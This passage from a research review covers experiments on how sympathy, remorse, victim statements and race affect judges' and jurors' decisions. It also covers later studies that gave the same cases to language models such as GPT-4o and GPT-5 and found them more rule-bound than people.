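Seven of the 17 judges whose defendant was Horvat upheld the conviction, compared with 13 of the 15 whose defendant was Vuković, a gap of about 45 percentage points. The precedent had no detectable effect. Nine of the 14 judges who read the precedent favouring the defence upheld the conviction, as did 11 of the 18 who read the one against it. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

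The judges' written reasons do not reveal this. They discuss the statute, the precedents and the danger of criminalizing ordinary military aid. According to the published abstract, they do not mention the defendant's characteristics. The nearest exception is a judge who upheld Horvat's conviction and dismissed "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over". Five judges who had Vuković and the precedent that helped him refused to follow it, for instance because they considered its wording a mere aside. Three who had Horvat and the precedent that hurt him still ruled for him. One of these called the question open, and another pointed out that Horvat, unlike the earlier defendant, had been nowhere near the crimes. Most of these arguments are reasonable individually, and only the comparison between the two groups suggests that something else influenced the rulings.

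The judges may have hidden their real reasons or been unaware of them. Wistrich and colleagues favour the second explanation, motivated reasoning, in which people look for arguments that would persuade a neutral observer of the conclusion they want, and then believe those arguments. They cite an experiment by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon in which participants decided whether a message on a website was more like a newspaper article, which can be libellous, or a telephone call. Participants leaned towards whichever answer favoured a likeable plaintiff or hurt an odious one. Participants then gave the same answer in an unrelated case, where it did not help the person they liked, which is hard to explain if they were merely concealing a preference.

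The size of the gap between the generals is less certain than its direction. Three judges gave written reasons that support the opposite of their recorded decision, presumably because they pressed the wrong button. Correcting these entries gives 9 of 17 for Horvat and 14 of 15 for Vuković, a gap of 40 points that is still hard to explain by chance. Two more judges whom the researchers counted in Horvat's favour gave no reasons, and one of them wrote only that there had not been enough time to form a judgment. Without those two, the gap is 33 points, and chance alone would produce one that large about 8% of the time. The defendant probably did affect these judges' decisions, but 45 points is an unreliable estimate of how much.

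Reports also differ on how many judges took part. Spamann and Klöhn gave the number as 32 in 2016, which matches the decisions counted above, but as 31 in 2024. They may have dropped the judge who ran out of time, though that is a guess. The difference of one judge does not change the result.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compares those 31 judges with 91 students from elite US law schools who decided the same case. The students' decisions followed the precedent and were not strongly linked to the defendant, which is what the professors had expected of the judges. The students also consulted the documents in a different pattern and wrote different kinds of reasons. Perhaps students treat a precedent as the answer because they have just spent years taking exams on case law, while judges have learned how often a precedent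 can be argued away. Whatever the reason, training in legal reasoning does not by itself produce the judges' pattern, which matters when researchers give the same appeal to language models.

### Sixty-one judges and a car accident

The next experiment of this kind found no effect of sympathy. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a lawsuit over a car accident, with facts that made either the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic. They had registered their plan in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the most striking analysis afterwards. The judges, sitting in a court in Wyoming or South Dakota, also had to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska. Depending on the court, they had to apply a firm rule (the law of the place where the accident happened) or a looser standard (the law of the state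 with the most significant relationship to the dispute).

Sample size may be one reason the results differ. With 32 judges split into two groups, a difference in yes-or-no rulings has to reach roughly 35 percentage points to be statistically significant, so any significant effect will look very large. With 61 judges, the threshold is still about 25 points. A study of that size would usually miss an effect like the 16 points in the visa case, so the accident result does not contradict the findings of Wistrich and colleagues. It is harder to reconcile with the 45-point effect in the generals' case, because a study with 61 judges would very probably have detected an effect that large.

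The kind of case may matter more. A general who gloats about dead enemies is likely to provoke a stronger reaction than either party to a road accident. Federal judges also know accident cases well, whereas Spamann and Klöhn chose the tribunal because its law would be unfamiliar. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the bankruptcy judges were doing routine work when they favoured the debtor with the sick mother.

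Weak precedents help to explain why the law made no visible difference in the generals' appeals, and one suggestion is that they also left sympathy to decide the outcome. But when researchers repeated the experiment with 299 judges from seven countries, and gave some of them a precedent that strongly favoured the defendant, the effect of precedent was still barely detectable, according to *Judges in the Lab*. The accident case is also evidence against the idea that sympathy takes over wherever the law fails to settle the matter. The law had at best a weak influence on those judges too, and many awarded full compensation where it seemed to require a cap on damages (Klerman and Spamann, 2021 draft). In a later summary, *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klerman (2023) describe some leaning towards plaintiffs, but none towards the more sympathetic party. Judges can evidently depart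 from the rule because of a general idea of what is fair to injured people, without favouring the person they like. If most of them were going to compensate the plaintiff in full anyway, the plaintiff's story could make little difference.

No one knows how often sympathy changes the outcome of real cases. In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) review research on judges and find no study that gives a usable estimate of how often politics, prejudice or other misjudgment skews judges' decisions. They add that scholars look for judges' failings, which probably makes judges seem worse than they are.

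### Reading only the words of the rule

If sympathy affects judgments through ambiguous rules, the way a judge reads a rule might limit that effect. Some judges focus on the plain meaning of the text, others on what the legislature intended or on which reading makes the best policy. In *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, Katz (2026) randomly assigned people to one of these three approaches and had them decide four short cases, each in a sympathetic or an unsympathetic version. Participants in the first study were 300 Americans without legal training, and those in the second were 339 legal practitioners in Israel, 18 of whom had served as judges.

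In one case, a law gives passengers $400 if "commencement of flight" is at least eight hours late. The plane left the terminal 7 hours and 55 minutes late and took off 7 minutes after that. The sympathetic passenger rarely complains and suffered badly from the delay, which the crew's negligence caused. The unsympathetic passenger files complaints habitually and was hardly troubled by the delay, which bad weather caused. Another case is about whether it is littering to leave containers of drinking water outdoors, for hikers in one version and for drug smugglers in the other. Katz also borrowed the forged visa case from Wistrich and colleagues, and the fourth case concerned a driver who dictated a text message.

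Among the Americans, sympathy had a significant effect in all four cases, but the effect depended on the instruction. The sympathetic version raised support for the person by 26.4 percentage points among those told to consider policy and by 21.7 points among those told to follow the legislature's intention. Support barely changed among those told to follow the plain meaning, falling by 1.5 points.

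Sympathy had less influence on the practitioners. It made a significant difference in the flight and water cases, but not in the visa or text message cases. In the two cases where it did matter, the gap was 27.9 points under the policy instruction, 25 under intention and 8.6 under plain meaning. These figures slightly overstate the advantage of plain meaning because they leave out the two cases without a significant effect to reduce, but the advantage remained when Katz analysed all four together. The practitioners may have been less swayed because of their training, or because Katz made them write down their reasons. The text message case had also changed. Both drivers killed somebody in the Israeli version, whereas in the American version the likeable driver only injured a pedestrian, so the effect of sympathy was mixed with the effect of harm.

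Katz suggests that plain meaning helps because focusing on the text gives people less to think about, which makes the litigant's character easier to ignore. Katz also tested whether the words of a rule leave less room for feeling because they are clearer than guesses about intention or policy. Neither how clear people found each rule nor how much their answers varied accounted for the benefit. An experimenter could put the instruction to follow a rule's plain meaning in a language model's prompt.

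But the instruction may also change which facts are relevant. A legislature that banned littering might well have wanted to spare people who leave water for hikers, so a participant told to think about intention or policy has some reason to ask who the water was for. Katz replies that the practitioners hardly ever relied on such facts, which influenced only 36 of their 1,316 written explanations, and that excluding those answers made almost no difference. This reply assumes that the written reasons are complete, and the appeals of the two generals give good grounds to doubt that. Lawyers may leave sympathy out of their reasons when it sways them, and they may also leave out that they deliberately considered what the water was for. Katz accepts that the studies cannot rule this out, and does not claim that plain meaning is the best way to read a statute. For example, under a ban on smoking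 "inside the restaurant", a person who reads only the text may excuse someone who stands just outside and lets the smoke drift in.

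## Human jurors and sentencing records

Unlike judges, American jurors have to be told the rules they are meant to apply, and they usually give no reasons for their decisions. They also deliberate in private, so researchers use mock trials and court records to study how sympathy affects them. These studies provide a second human benchmark for language models.

### Stories and close cases

The most influential theory of how jurors decide is the story model of the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie. They showed a filmed re-enactment of a murder trial to people called for jury duty, then asked each to explain their verdict. Nearly half of what these people relied on had not come up in the trial, according to an account by Alaska's Geophysical Institute. They had supplied it from what they knew or assumed about how people behave.

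In *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1986) propose that jurors first turn the evidence into a story about who did what and why. Jurors then compare that story with the verdicts the law allows and choose the one that fits best.

Suppose the evidence left open whether Dana meant to keep the $900. A juror who has heard about her hungry childhood might believe she was frightened and planned to return the money on payday, while a juror who knows only that the cash is missing might believe she meant to keep it. Both can apply the definition of theft correctly and reach different verdicts. If the story model is right, sympathy can change a verdict by changing what a juror believes happened, without any juror deciding to ignore the law.

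The order of the evidence also affects verdicts. In a later experiment, verdicts changed when the story was harder to piece together, even though participants remembered the evidence equally well. An experimenter who retells Dana's case to a language model should therefore keep the order of events fixed or test its effect separately.

The Jury Expert's *Jury Decision Making in Excuse Defense Cases* (2015) applies the model to defences that depend on the defendant's state of mind. Nobody can observe intent directly, so jurors in these cases have to infer a good deal.

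For their 1966 book *The American Jury*, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in real criminal trials to report how the jury had decided and how they would have decided without one. When the two disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. Kalven and Zeisel attributed most disagreements to different readings of reasonable doubt, different views of the evidence, feelings about the defendant, and jurors' objections to the law itself. According to *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, they believed these influences worked mainly where the judge thought the evidence could support either verdict. The idea that doubt about the facts frees jurors to follow their sentiments became known as the liberation hypothesis.

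The same article repeats part of the study with data collected almost 50 years later. Judges and juries agreed about as often as before, and judges convicted more often than juries when the evidence was of medium strength. But that pattern would also appear if jurors demanded more proof than judges do. Farrell and Givelber note in *Liberation Reconsidered* that no earlier study had directly measured whether jurors' reported sentiments explained the disagreements. Kalven and Zeisel had only the judges' opinions about what had influenced the jury. So it is fairly well established that juries are more lenient in close cases, but much less well established that sympathy is the reason.

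Language models may have a similar weakness, since Huang and Zhang's moved most on the vignettes where their answers were already divided.

### Hard childhoods and damaged brains

Mitigating evidence has its clearest effect on mock jurors who must choose between death and life in prison. In an experiment that the Council on Criminal Justice (2024) summarizes, Vaughan and Holleran gave 1,493 people the facts of a murder, randomly varying the type of murder and the defendant's race and childhood. When participants were told nothing about his childhood, 36 percent chose death. That fell to 23 percent when his parents had abandoned and emotionally neglected him, 19 percent when he had suffered severe sexual abuse, and 17 percent when he had suffered severe physical abuse. The defendant's race made no measurable difference.

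Participants also rated how culpable the defendant was, how dangerous he would be in future and how much sympathy they felt for him. The abuse lowered perceived culpability and raised sympathy, but did not make him seem more dangerous. Sympathy accounted for 82 to 84 percent of the effect explained by these ratings. The participants seem more like Justice Brennan's juror, who is moved by the defendant's childhood, than Justice O'Connor's, who uses it to reason about culpability.

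The figure can't settle their argument, though. Vaughan and Holleran randomized the childhoods but not the participants' sympathy, so someone already inclined to spare the defendant may report more sympathy for that reason. The childhood was also the only mitigating evidence, which probably gave it more weight than it would have among the many details of a real sentencing hearing.

In other experiments, evidence that the defendant had been abused has variously reduced support for the death penalty, increased it or made no difference. Real judges may be less receptive than Vaughan and Holleran's participants. *Bio-behavioral scientific evidence alters judges' sentencing decision-making* cites reviews of case law in which childhood trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder were among the least mitigating conditions. It also cites experiments in which judges and mock jurors gave more weight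 to organic brain disorders. These results are compatible with Vaughan and Holleran's, because abuse can be mitigating and still carry less weight than a brain tumour.

The evidence on mental illness is more mixed. Holmes and Beazley, in *Juror Decision-Making Concerning Defendants with Mental Health Conditions*, reviewed 32 mock-juror studies published between 2010 and 2024, all but one from the United States or Canada. Some found that a diagnosis helped the defendant, some that it hurt and some that it made no difference, and results varied as much among the better studies as among the weaker ones. This is partly because "mental illness" covers everything from psychosis to psychopathy. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, a review, describes an experiment in which brain evidence reduced death sentences for defendants with schizophrenia but not for those with psychopathy.

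Lawyers have long worried that evidence of a disorder can both help and hurt a defendant, because someone who cannot control himself may seem less blameworthy but more dangerous. Allen, Vold and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments*, suspected that earlier studies had missed this because they asked only one question about punishment. They had 330 Americans sentence a man for sexual assault. Some read that he had a tumour in a brain region that controls impulses, some that psychologists had diagnosed an impulse control disorder, and some that he was healthy. Participants could give him up to four years in prison, followed by up to four years of involuntary hospital treatment.

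Participants sentenced the healthy man to an average of 2.49 years in prison, the man with the psychological diagnosis to 1.65 years and the man with the tumour to 0.95 years. But they also kept the man with the tumour in hospital longer than the man with the psychological diagnosis, so the prison terms alone don't show the tumour's full effect.

Participants seemed to base the longer hospital stay on what he deserved and on a possible duty to give him medical care. Fear of what he might do next did not explain it very well, so even this fairly clean demonstration of the double edge gives little support to the usual explanation for it.

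Other studies offer better evidence of backfiring. Allen and colleagues cite one in which evidence of biological risk factors made a defendant seem less responsible but more likely to reoffend. In another study they cite, brain scans increased death sentence recommendations when the prosecution introduced them. Still, *Does Watching a Play about the Teenage Brain Affect Attitudes* concludes from experiments and an analysis of 800 real cases that brain evidence more often helps the defendant. A model that gives a longer sentence after reading about a disorder would depart from the usual human pattern, though some people do the same.

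Disorders affect verdicts less than punishments. *Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense* (2011) pools four experiments in which the defence used brain evidence to contest the defendant's state of mind, which is legally relevant to guilt. Neuroscientific testimony did more than clinical psychological testimony to convince participants that the defendant had less control over his actions, but it did not change their verdicts. Adding brain images to the testimony made no difference. People can evidently fail to respond to relevant facts as well as respond to irrelevant ones.

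### Remorse before and after the verdict

A defendant who tearfully apologizes before the verdict comes close to confessing, but the same apology after conviction may shorten the sentence. Greberman and Berryessa (2025) call remorse a double-edged sword for this reason, and add that it can also cause a defendant to lose an appeal.

*The 'emotional defendant effect'* (van Doorn and Kunst, 2025) reviews 32 experiments on defendants' emotions, which weakly suggest that remorse makes people more likely to judge a defendant guilty but more lenient in sentencing. Of the five experiments that tested whether remorse affects judgments of guilt, three found a significant effect, mostly towards guilt. Of the eleven that tested whether it affects the sentence, five found a significant effect, mostly towards leniency. None of the five experiments that tested a defendant's emotions at sentencing for rape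 or sexual assault found any effect.

Remorse can have the opposite effect depending on what else the defendant says. In a study by Jehle and colleagues, 188 students watched a video of a defendant in a homicide case. Remorse led to more guilty verdicts when he gave no explanation for what had happened, but to fewer when he denied the offence, presumably because the students then took it as sorrow about the death and not as an admission. Status also mattered in another experiment, where remorse made a male medical director seem guiltier but a male junior doctor less guilty.

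As with the experiments on judges, small samples may have hidden real effects. Only six of the 32 experiments clearly had at least 50 participants per condition, and even with 50, a gap in yes-or-no verdicts has to reach about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. So the six sentencing experiments that found no significant effect of remorse don't rule one out. Most of the 32 experiments used students, though studies comparing students with other adults have mostly found no significant difference between them.

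In most experiments that varied how much emotion a defendant showed, participants thought defendants who showed little emotion were guiltier than more emotional ones. In all five experiments that tested anger, participants also thought angry defendants were guiltier than calm ones. Some researchers argue that anger is more common among people who are falsely accused, so jurors may be mistaking a sign of innocence for a sign of guilt.

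Remorse was the most common mitigating factor in a survey of Crown Courts in England and Wales, where judges cited it as a reason for reducing the sentence in more than 20 percent of all cases (Canton (2018), in *How remorse alone can sometimes change the past*). The survey can't show how much remorse shortened those sentences. In experiments with American judges, apologizing to the judge often didn't help and could even do harm.

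### Grief, anger and the facts of a loss

In *The impact of victim impact statements on legal decisions* (2021), Kunst and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of victim impact statements, the evidence at issue in *Booth* and *Payne*, and judged it too early for firm conclusions. Their review is narrative, so it gives no average effect size. *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* (Skorinko, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) tallies the review's results. The statements led to more death sentences in 7 of 24 experiments on capital punishment, and to harsher sentences in 5 of 7 experiments on other punishments. Five studies of real case files found no link.

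Results vary widely between experiments. Paternoster and Deise showed 135 people a video of a real capital trial, with the victim impact evidence edited out for 62 of them. Among those who saw the evidence, 62.5 percent chose death, compared with 17.5 percent of the others (Death Penalty Information Center's *Studies*). That gap of 45 percentage points is far from typical. *The Effects of Impact Statements on Jurors' Decisions* reports an experiment that varied both the statements and the balance of aggravating and mitigating evidence. The statements had little influence, while the strength of the evidence strongly predicted the sentence.

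Removing a whole statement takes away both what the family lost and how they feel about it, and *Payne* allows a state to let jurors consider the loss. Four experiments by Skorinko and colleagues, with 881 participants in all, come a little closer to separating the two. In the first, everyone read statements from a murdered man's fiancée and father. In the low-impact version, the fiancée says the couple were planning to marry, and the father says he is devastated and struggling to keep up at work. In the high-impact version, she says the murder has destroyed her plans for the future, and he describes the damage to both parents' work and mental health.

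The high-impact statements made participants consider the defendant more culpable, both in that case and in an armed robbery, and led to more death sentences in the fourth experiment. These statements still mix information with feeling, because the father in the high-impact version reports more harm as well as more grief. The effect on culpability is harder to defend than the effect on the sentence, because a family's suffering does not make the killer more responsible for the killing. On Chief Justice Rehnquist's account, it may justify more punishment.

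Comparing one emotion with another isolates the effect of tone better. In *The Impact of Angry Versus Sad Victim Impact Statements*, Schweitzer, Wilkowski and colleagues (2017) showed the penalty phase of a capital trial to 581 "death-qualified" people, meaning that their views on capital punishment would not have excluded them from a capital jury. Those who saw angry statements chose death more often than those who saw sad ones, which suggests that tone itself affects the choice of sentence.

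Tone may have less effect in real statements. Palo Alto University's *Letting them speak* summarizes an analysis of capital trial transcripts, which found that the statements were much less inflammatory than people commonly think and expressed more sadness than anger. The analysis also found that prosecutors greatly influenced what the witnesses said.

### Whose death counted in Georgia

The best-known evidence from court records is about the race of murder victims. Warren McCleskey, a Black man, received a death sentence in Georgia for killing a white police officer. He challenged the sentence using a study by the law professor David Baldus and two colleagues, who had analysed more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s.

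Before any adjustment, death sentences were almost 11 times as common in cases with white victims as in cases with Black victims. But killings of white and Black victims differed in other ways, such as how often they happened during a robbery. After adjusting for such differences, Baldus found the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white.

Equal Justice Initiative's *The Legacy of McCleskey v. Kemp* describes killers of white victims as 4.3 times more likely to receive a death sentence. This is a common mistake, because 4.3 is a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If killers of Black victims had a 20 percent chance of a death sentence, odds 4.3 times as high would give killers of white victims a 52 percent chance, which is only 2.6 times as high. The ratio of odds and the ratio of chances are close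 only when death sentences are rare.

McCleskey's lawyers concentrated on murders like his, which were neither the most nor the least aggravated. Among these, killers of white victims were 2.4 times as likely to receive a death sentence as killers of Black victims. Kalven and Zeisel would have expected sentiment to matter most in roughly these cases, because the crime alone did not determine the sentence.

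In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld McCleskey's death sentence by five votes to four. Justice Powell objected that McCleskey offered "no evidence specific to his own case" (quoted in *Baldus and the Legacy of McCleskey v. Kemp*, 2012). Courts routinely accepted the types of statistics McCleskey relied on as proof of discrimination in housing and employment, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp*.

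In a dissenting passage printed in the Texas Observer (1988), Brennan argued that there was "a better than even chance" that race would influence a Georgia death sentence. The arithmetic supports him if the adjustment is sound. When one group's rate is 2.4 times another's, lowering the first rate to match the second would remove 1 − 1/2.4, or 58 percent, of the first group's death sentences. But the figures don't identify which defendants make up that 58 percent, so Powell was right that they could not prove what had happened in McCleskey's case. The justices disagreed about whether a high probability of bias was enough. A researcher who finds a pattern in a language model's verdicts is in a better position, because they can change the victim's race in a single case and run it many times.

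Phillips and Marceau note in *Whom the State Kills* that the figure comes from what Baldus called his Charging and Sentencing Study. Prosecutors decide whether to seek death before any jury can impose it, so the gap reflects their choices as well as jurors' and does not show that jurors felt less sympathy for Black victims.

Later researchers followed the Georgia cases to execution. The state executed 2.26 percent of defendants who had killed a white victim and 0.13 percent of those who had killed a Black victim, a 17-fold difference (Death Penalty Information Center's *Study Finds Staggering Race-of-Victim Disparities in Georgia Executions*). The lower rate is based on only two executions among 1,503 defendants, so one or two more would have changed the ratio a great deal. The rates also don't account for differences between the crimes. In Philadelphia, Baldus and his colleagues found that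 the odds of a death sentence were 3.9 times as high for Black defendants, after accounting for case differences such as the severity of the crime (Death Penalty Information Center's *The Death Penalty in Black and White*).

Gaps in ordinary prison terms are much smaller. Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith (2025), in *What is the external validity of sentencing research?*, combined studies of real sentences, 66 on race and 74 on gender. Offenders from racial minorities received terms 2 to 3 percent longer than otherwise similar offenders, and women received terms 13 percent shorter than men's. The gender gap varied widely between jurisdictions and disappeared in some. These averages describe offenders, not victims, and leave out the decision whether to send someone to prison.

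### Vignettes and records

Sentencing records rarely isolate the effect of a single detail the way a randomized vignette does. Skorinko and colleagues describe a study of more than 1,000 real sentencing decisions in which sentences were longer when more victims gave statements and when they gave them orally. But victims were also more likely to give statements when the crime was more severe, so severity could explain at least some of the difference. Statistical adjustment can account only for factors that were recorded, and court files usually include the victim's race but not how much the jurors liked the victim.

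Controlling for too many factors is also a problem. Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith point out that some researchers control for the presumptive sentence, the one the guidelines recommend, even though the judge can influence it. If a judge's sympathy affects the findings that go into that recommendation, controlling for the recommendation hides part of the effect of sympathy.

Sentencing records have the advantage of showing what people do when a defendant will go to prison or die. They reflect the whole trial, the jury's deliberations and the prosecutor's choices, all of which most vignettes leave out. They also show how common a situation is. A detail that shifts mock jurors' judgments by 20 points matters little in practice if it seldom arises, or if opposing lawyers usually have an answer to it.

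Like a mock juror, a language model in an experiment reads a short text and faces no consequences. The fairest human comparison is therefore with people who read the same text and answered the same question. Court records are more useful for judging whether a model would make real sentencing more or less equal.

The sizes below come from different questions and scales, so they can't be ranked against one another.

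| Cue | Usual direction | Typical size | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse or neglect in childhood | Fewer death sentences | 13 to 19 points fewer in one large experiment | Moderate for mock jurors, low for real sentences |
| Mental or brain disorder | Often less prison, sometimes more confinement in hospital | 0.8 to 1.5 years less prison, out of a possible 4, in one experiment | Low, because results differ by diagnosis and study |
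| Remorse before the verdict | Towards guilt, unless the defendant denies the offence | No reliable average; 3 of 5 experiments significant | Low |
| Remorse at sentencing | Lighter sentence | No reliable average; 5 of 11 experiments significant | Low to moderate |
| Victim impact statement | Harsher sentence | From no detectable effect to 45 points more death sentences | Low for capital cases, moderate for other sentences |
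| Angry rather than sad statement | More death sentences | No reliable average | Low, because it rests mainly on one experiment |
| White rather than Black murder victim | More death sentences | Odds 4.3 times as high in Georgia in the 1970s | High that a gap existed, low that jurors' sympathy caused it |
| Female rather than male offender | Shorter prison term | 13 percent shorter | High for the average, low that sympathy explains it |

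## Language models given the judges' cases

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same war crimes appeal papers that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Norton and Rapoport (2025) report that GPT-4o received a set of facts, the briefs, and summaries of the trial judgment and the statute. The experiment again varied whether the general was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the precedent supported or undermined his conviction.

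Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist judge because its rulings depended heavily on the precedent and did not change with the general's character. The judges, by contrast, had upheld the conviction far more often when the general was unrepentant, and the precedent had made no detectable difference to their rulings. Law students had decided the appeal much as GPT-4o did.

Attempts to make GPT-4o behave more like the human judges failed. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary drafted by Claude and edited by Posner and Saran, describes two of them. One prompt asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and the other told it to consider sympathy. Even when GPT-4o's answers mentioned the sympathetic facts, they treated them as legally irrelevant. The first version of Posner and Saran's paper, from January 2025, reported "little success" with their prompts, and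 the October 2025 revision reported "no success".

A few failed prompts are not enough to support the summary's conclusion that formalism is deeply embedded in GPT-4o's architecture. The formalism could just as well come from the later training that turns a raw model into a careful assistant. The instruction to consider sympathy was also odd, because GPT-4o was deciding whether a conviction was legally sound, and a general's remorse has no bearing on that. GPT-4o was legally correct to dismiss it. We learn little from this about how GPT-4o would treat remorse at sentencing, where the law allows it to count.

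The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner offered another explanation in an April 2026 lecture. He argued that models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, without access to what really moved the judges. The generals' appeal illustrates this, because the judges' written reasons hardly touched on the defendant's character. A model trained on many such opinions would learn the stated reasons but not how the defendant's character influenced the judges. However, models also train on novels, news stories and forum posts, which are full of sympathy, so his argument explains at most how a model answers when asked to act as a judge.

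### A case with a right answer

Posner and Saran's 2026 paper *Silicon Formalism* repeats the car accident experiment with GPT-5. Klerman and Spamann had divided their judges among eight versions of the case, which differed in the court, the states involved and the more sympathetic party. GPT-5 followed the law in every run, while the judges did so only 52 percent of the time, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also never departed from the law, though some other models did. Posner and Saran caution that where the law is a loose standard, a judge who departs from the obvious reading may be using discretion that the standard allows.

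The score of 52 percent is more likely to reflect many of the judges ignoring the cap on damages than guesswork. If the cap applied in half of the versions, as one would expect from a balanced design, a judge who always awarded full compensation would be right half the time.

The gap between GPT-5 and the judges therefore has little to do with sympathy. Klerman and Spamann found no effect of sympathy on the judges, although Lawtee Blog describes them as swayed by it. The experiment does show that GPT-5 never changed its answer when the other party became the likeable one. But the case was an easy test of resistance to sympathy, because the choice-of-law rule, once identified, settles which state's law applies.

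### Told to follow the law, told to be fair

Cases where a rule conflicts with fairness are a harder test. Katz and Zamir (2026) ran six experiments with short cases of this kind in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, collecting about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and with legal professionals, some of them judges.

Unlike the people, the models did not balance law and justice. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, they largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave. When told to decide by justice, the models disregarded the legal rules.

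Suppose Dana meant to keep the $900, then felt ashamed and put it back an hour later. The theft was complete when she took the money. Going by these results, a model told to apply the law would convict her, and the same model told to do justice would probably clear her, giving little weight to the definition of theft. People would tend to give some weight to both law and justice under either instruction.

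The second half of that finding changes how to read *Judge AI*. Models can evidently set a rule aside for the sake of fairness, but they apply whichever standard the prompt names, law or fairness, and give the other very little weight. An experimenter who asks for a legal ruling has therefore already decided much of the result.

Katz and Zamir also tried the two kinds of prompt that had failed on GPT-4o in the generals' appeal. Telling models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less formalist, although they remained far more rigid than people. Both studies tested GPT-4o, so a difference between models can't fully explain the different results. A prompt may have more effect when the cases are short than when the model reads a packet of briefs. Small shifts are also easier to detect in tens of thousands of decisions.

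The studies also differ on precedent, which strongly affected GPT-4o in the generals' appeal but had little effect on the models in Katz and Zamir's cases. This may be because the precedent in the generals' appeal supplied the rule that the whole appeal depended on. If a short case already states a clear rule and the model follows it, adding a precedent would not change the model's decision.

GPT-4o was just as rigid in experiments on contracts in which one party falls into genuine hardship, which Katz's research page, *AI and the Law*, describes. People sometimes waived their rights or even shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared losses, and it treated strict enforcement as right in principle as well as in law. The law doesn't oblige anyone to enforce a contract, so legal duty cannot explain GPT-4o's choices.

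The models' decisions also varied less than people's did. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases of rape and violence, and the prison terms they chose also varied much less than those chosen by 123 retired judges.

These comparisons are slightly unfair to the judges, though. The spread among 123 judges includes differences between people, while the spread among many runs of one model is closer to that of a single judge deciding the same case repeatedly. Models are also inconsistent on some kinds of cases. GPT-4o often contradicted itself on the appeals Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used, which had divided real judges.

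### How much room the law left

Sympathy can change a ruling only if the ruling was in some doubt. Suppose that, given a precedent favouring the prosecution, a model upholds the general's conviction 99.3 percent of the time, or with odds of 150 to 1. If a sympathetic defendant cuts those odds to a third, the rate falls to 98 percent, and a researcher would need about 1,200 runs of each version to detect the change reliably. The same cut in odds would lower a rate of 50 percent to 25 percent. An experiment can therefore miss a strong influence if it uses a case that the model almost always decides the same way.

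The weak precedents in the generals' appeal may have left the judges with an open question that they could decide out of sympathy. GPT-4o's rulings followed the same precedents closely, so the question may never have been open for the model. If so, the judges and the model differ first in how they treat precedent, and may or may not also differ in how they respond to people.

A researcher could separate the two by giving the model many appeals without sympathetic details, keeping those on which its rulings split, and then making one party likeable. Huang and Zhang's results on divided vignettes suggest that selecting split cases would matter.

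The models' training data may also have included these experiments. *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) gives the knowledge cutoffs as October 2023 for GPT-4o and September 2024 for GPT-5. Spamann and Klöhn published the generals' case in 2016. Klerman and Spamann summarized the accident case on a law blog in July 2023 and published their article in a journal the next year. GPT-5 could have been trained on text explaining that the sympathetic details are irrelevant and how the law applies to each version.

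Asking GPT-5 would not settle this, because models can't reliably report what was in their training data. A researcher could instead invent a new accident in two other states, keep the legal structure, and see whether GPT-5 still gets a perfect score. Memory is unlikely to account for everything, since Katz and Zamir found the same rigidity in six experiments of their own.

Sympathy should also matter least in an appeal on a point of law, because the facts are agreed, nobody testifies, and the court isn't choosing a punishment. A model that ignores remorse in such an appeal might still give a remorseful burglar a lighter sentence, as the law expects. The study with the retired judges did include sentencing, but its finding about consistency doesn't show whether a sadder story would have led to shorter sentences.

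Finally, the evidence covers few cases and older models. Posner and Saran ran the generals' appeal many times, but it is only one case, and Katz and Zamir's 50,000 decisions come from three models in six experiments. Newer models have replaced all of these. Posner and Saran take the perfect scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as a sign that models become more formalist as they improve. That may be true for cases with a right answer, but testing whether better models are also harder to sway would require a closer case.

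### Advocates of different strengths

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) deliberately used 15 close cases that had divided appeal judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of every dispute. Twenty models or model settings, including versions of three of the advocates, acted as judges. In each of the 24,000 trials, a judge model read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, then had to decide as a court in the country concerned would. The two arguments always came from different advocates and appeared in random order.

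Every advocate argued both sides of every dispute, so if the advocacy did not affect a judge model's decisions, each advocate would win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as the distance from that result. For two advocates who win m₁ and m₂ of their n contests, persuadability is |m₁ − m₂| / 2n, which is 0 if they win equally often, 0.25 if one wins three quarters of the contests, and 0.5 if one always wins.

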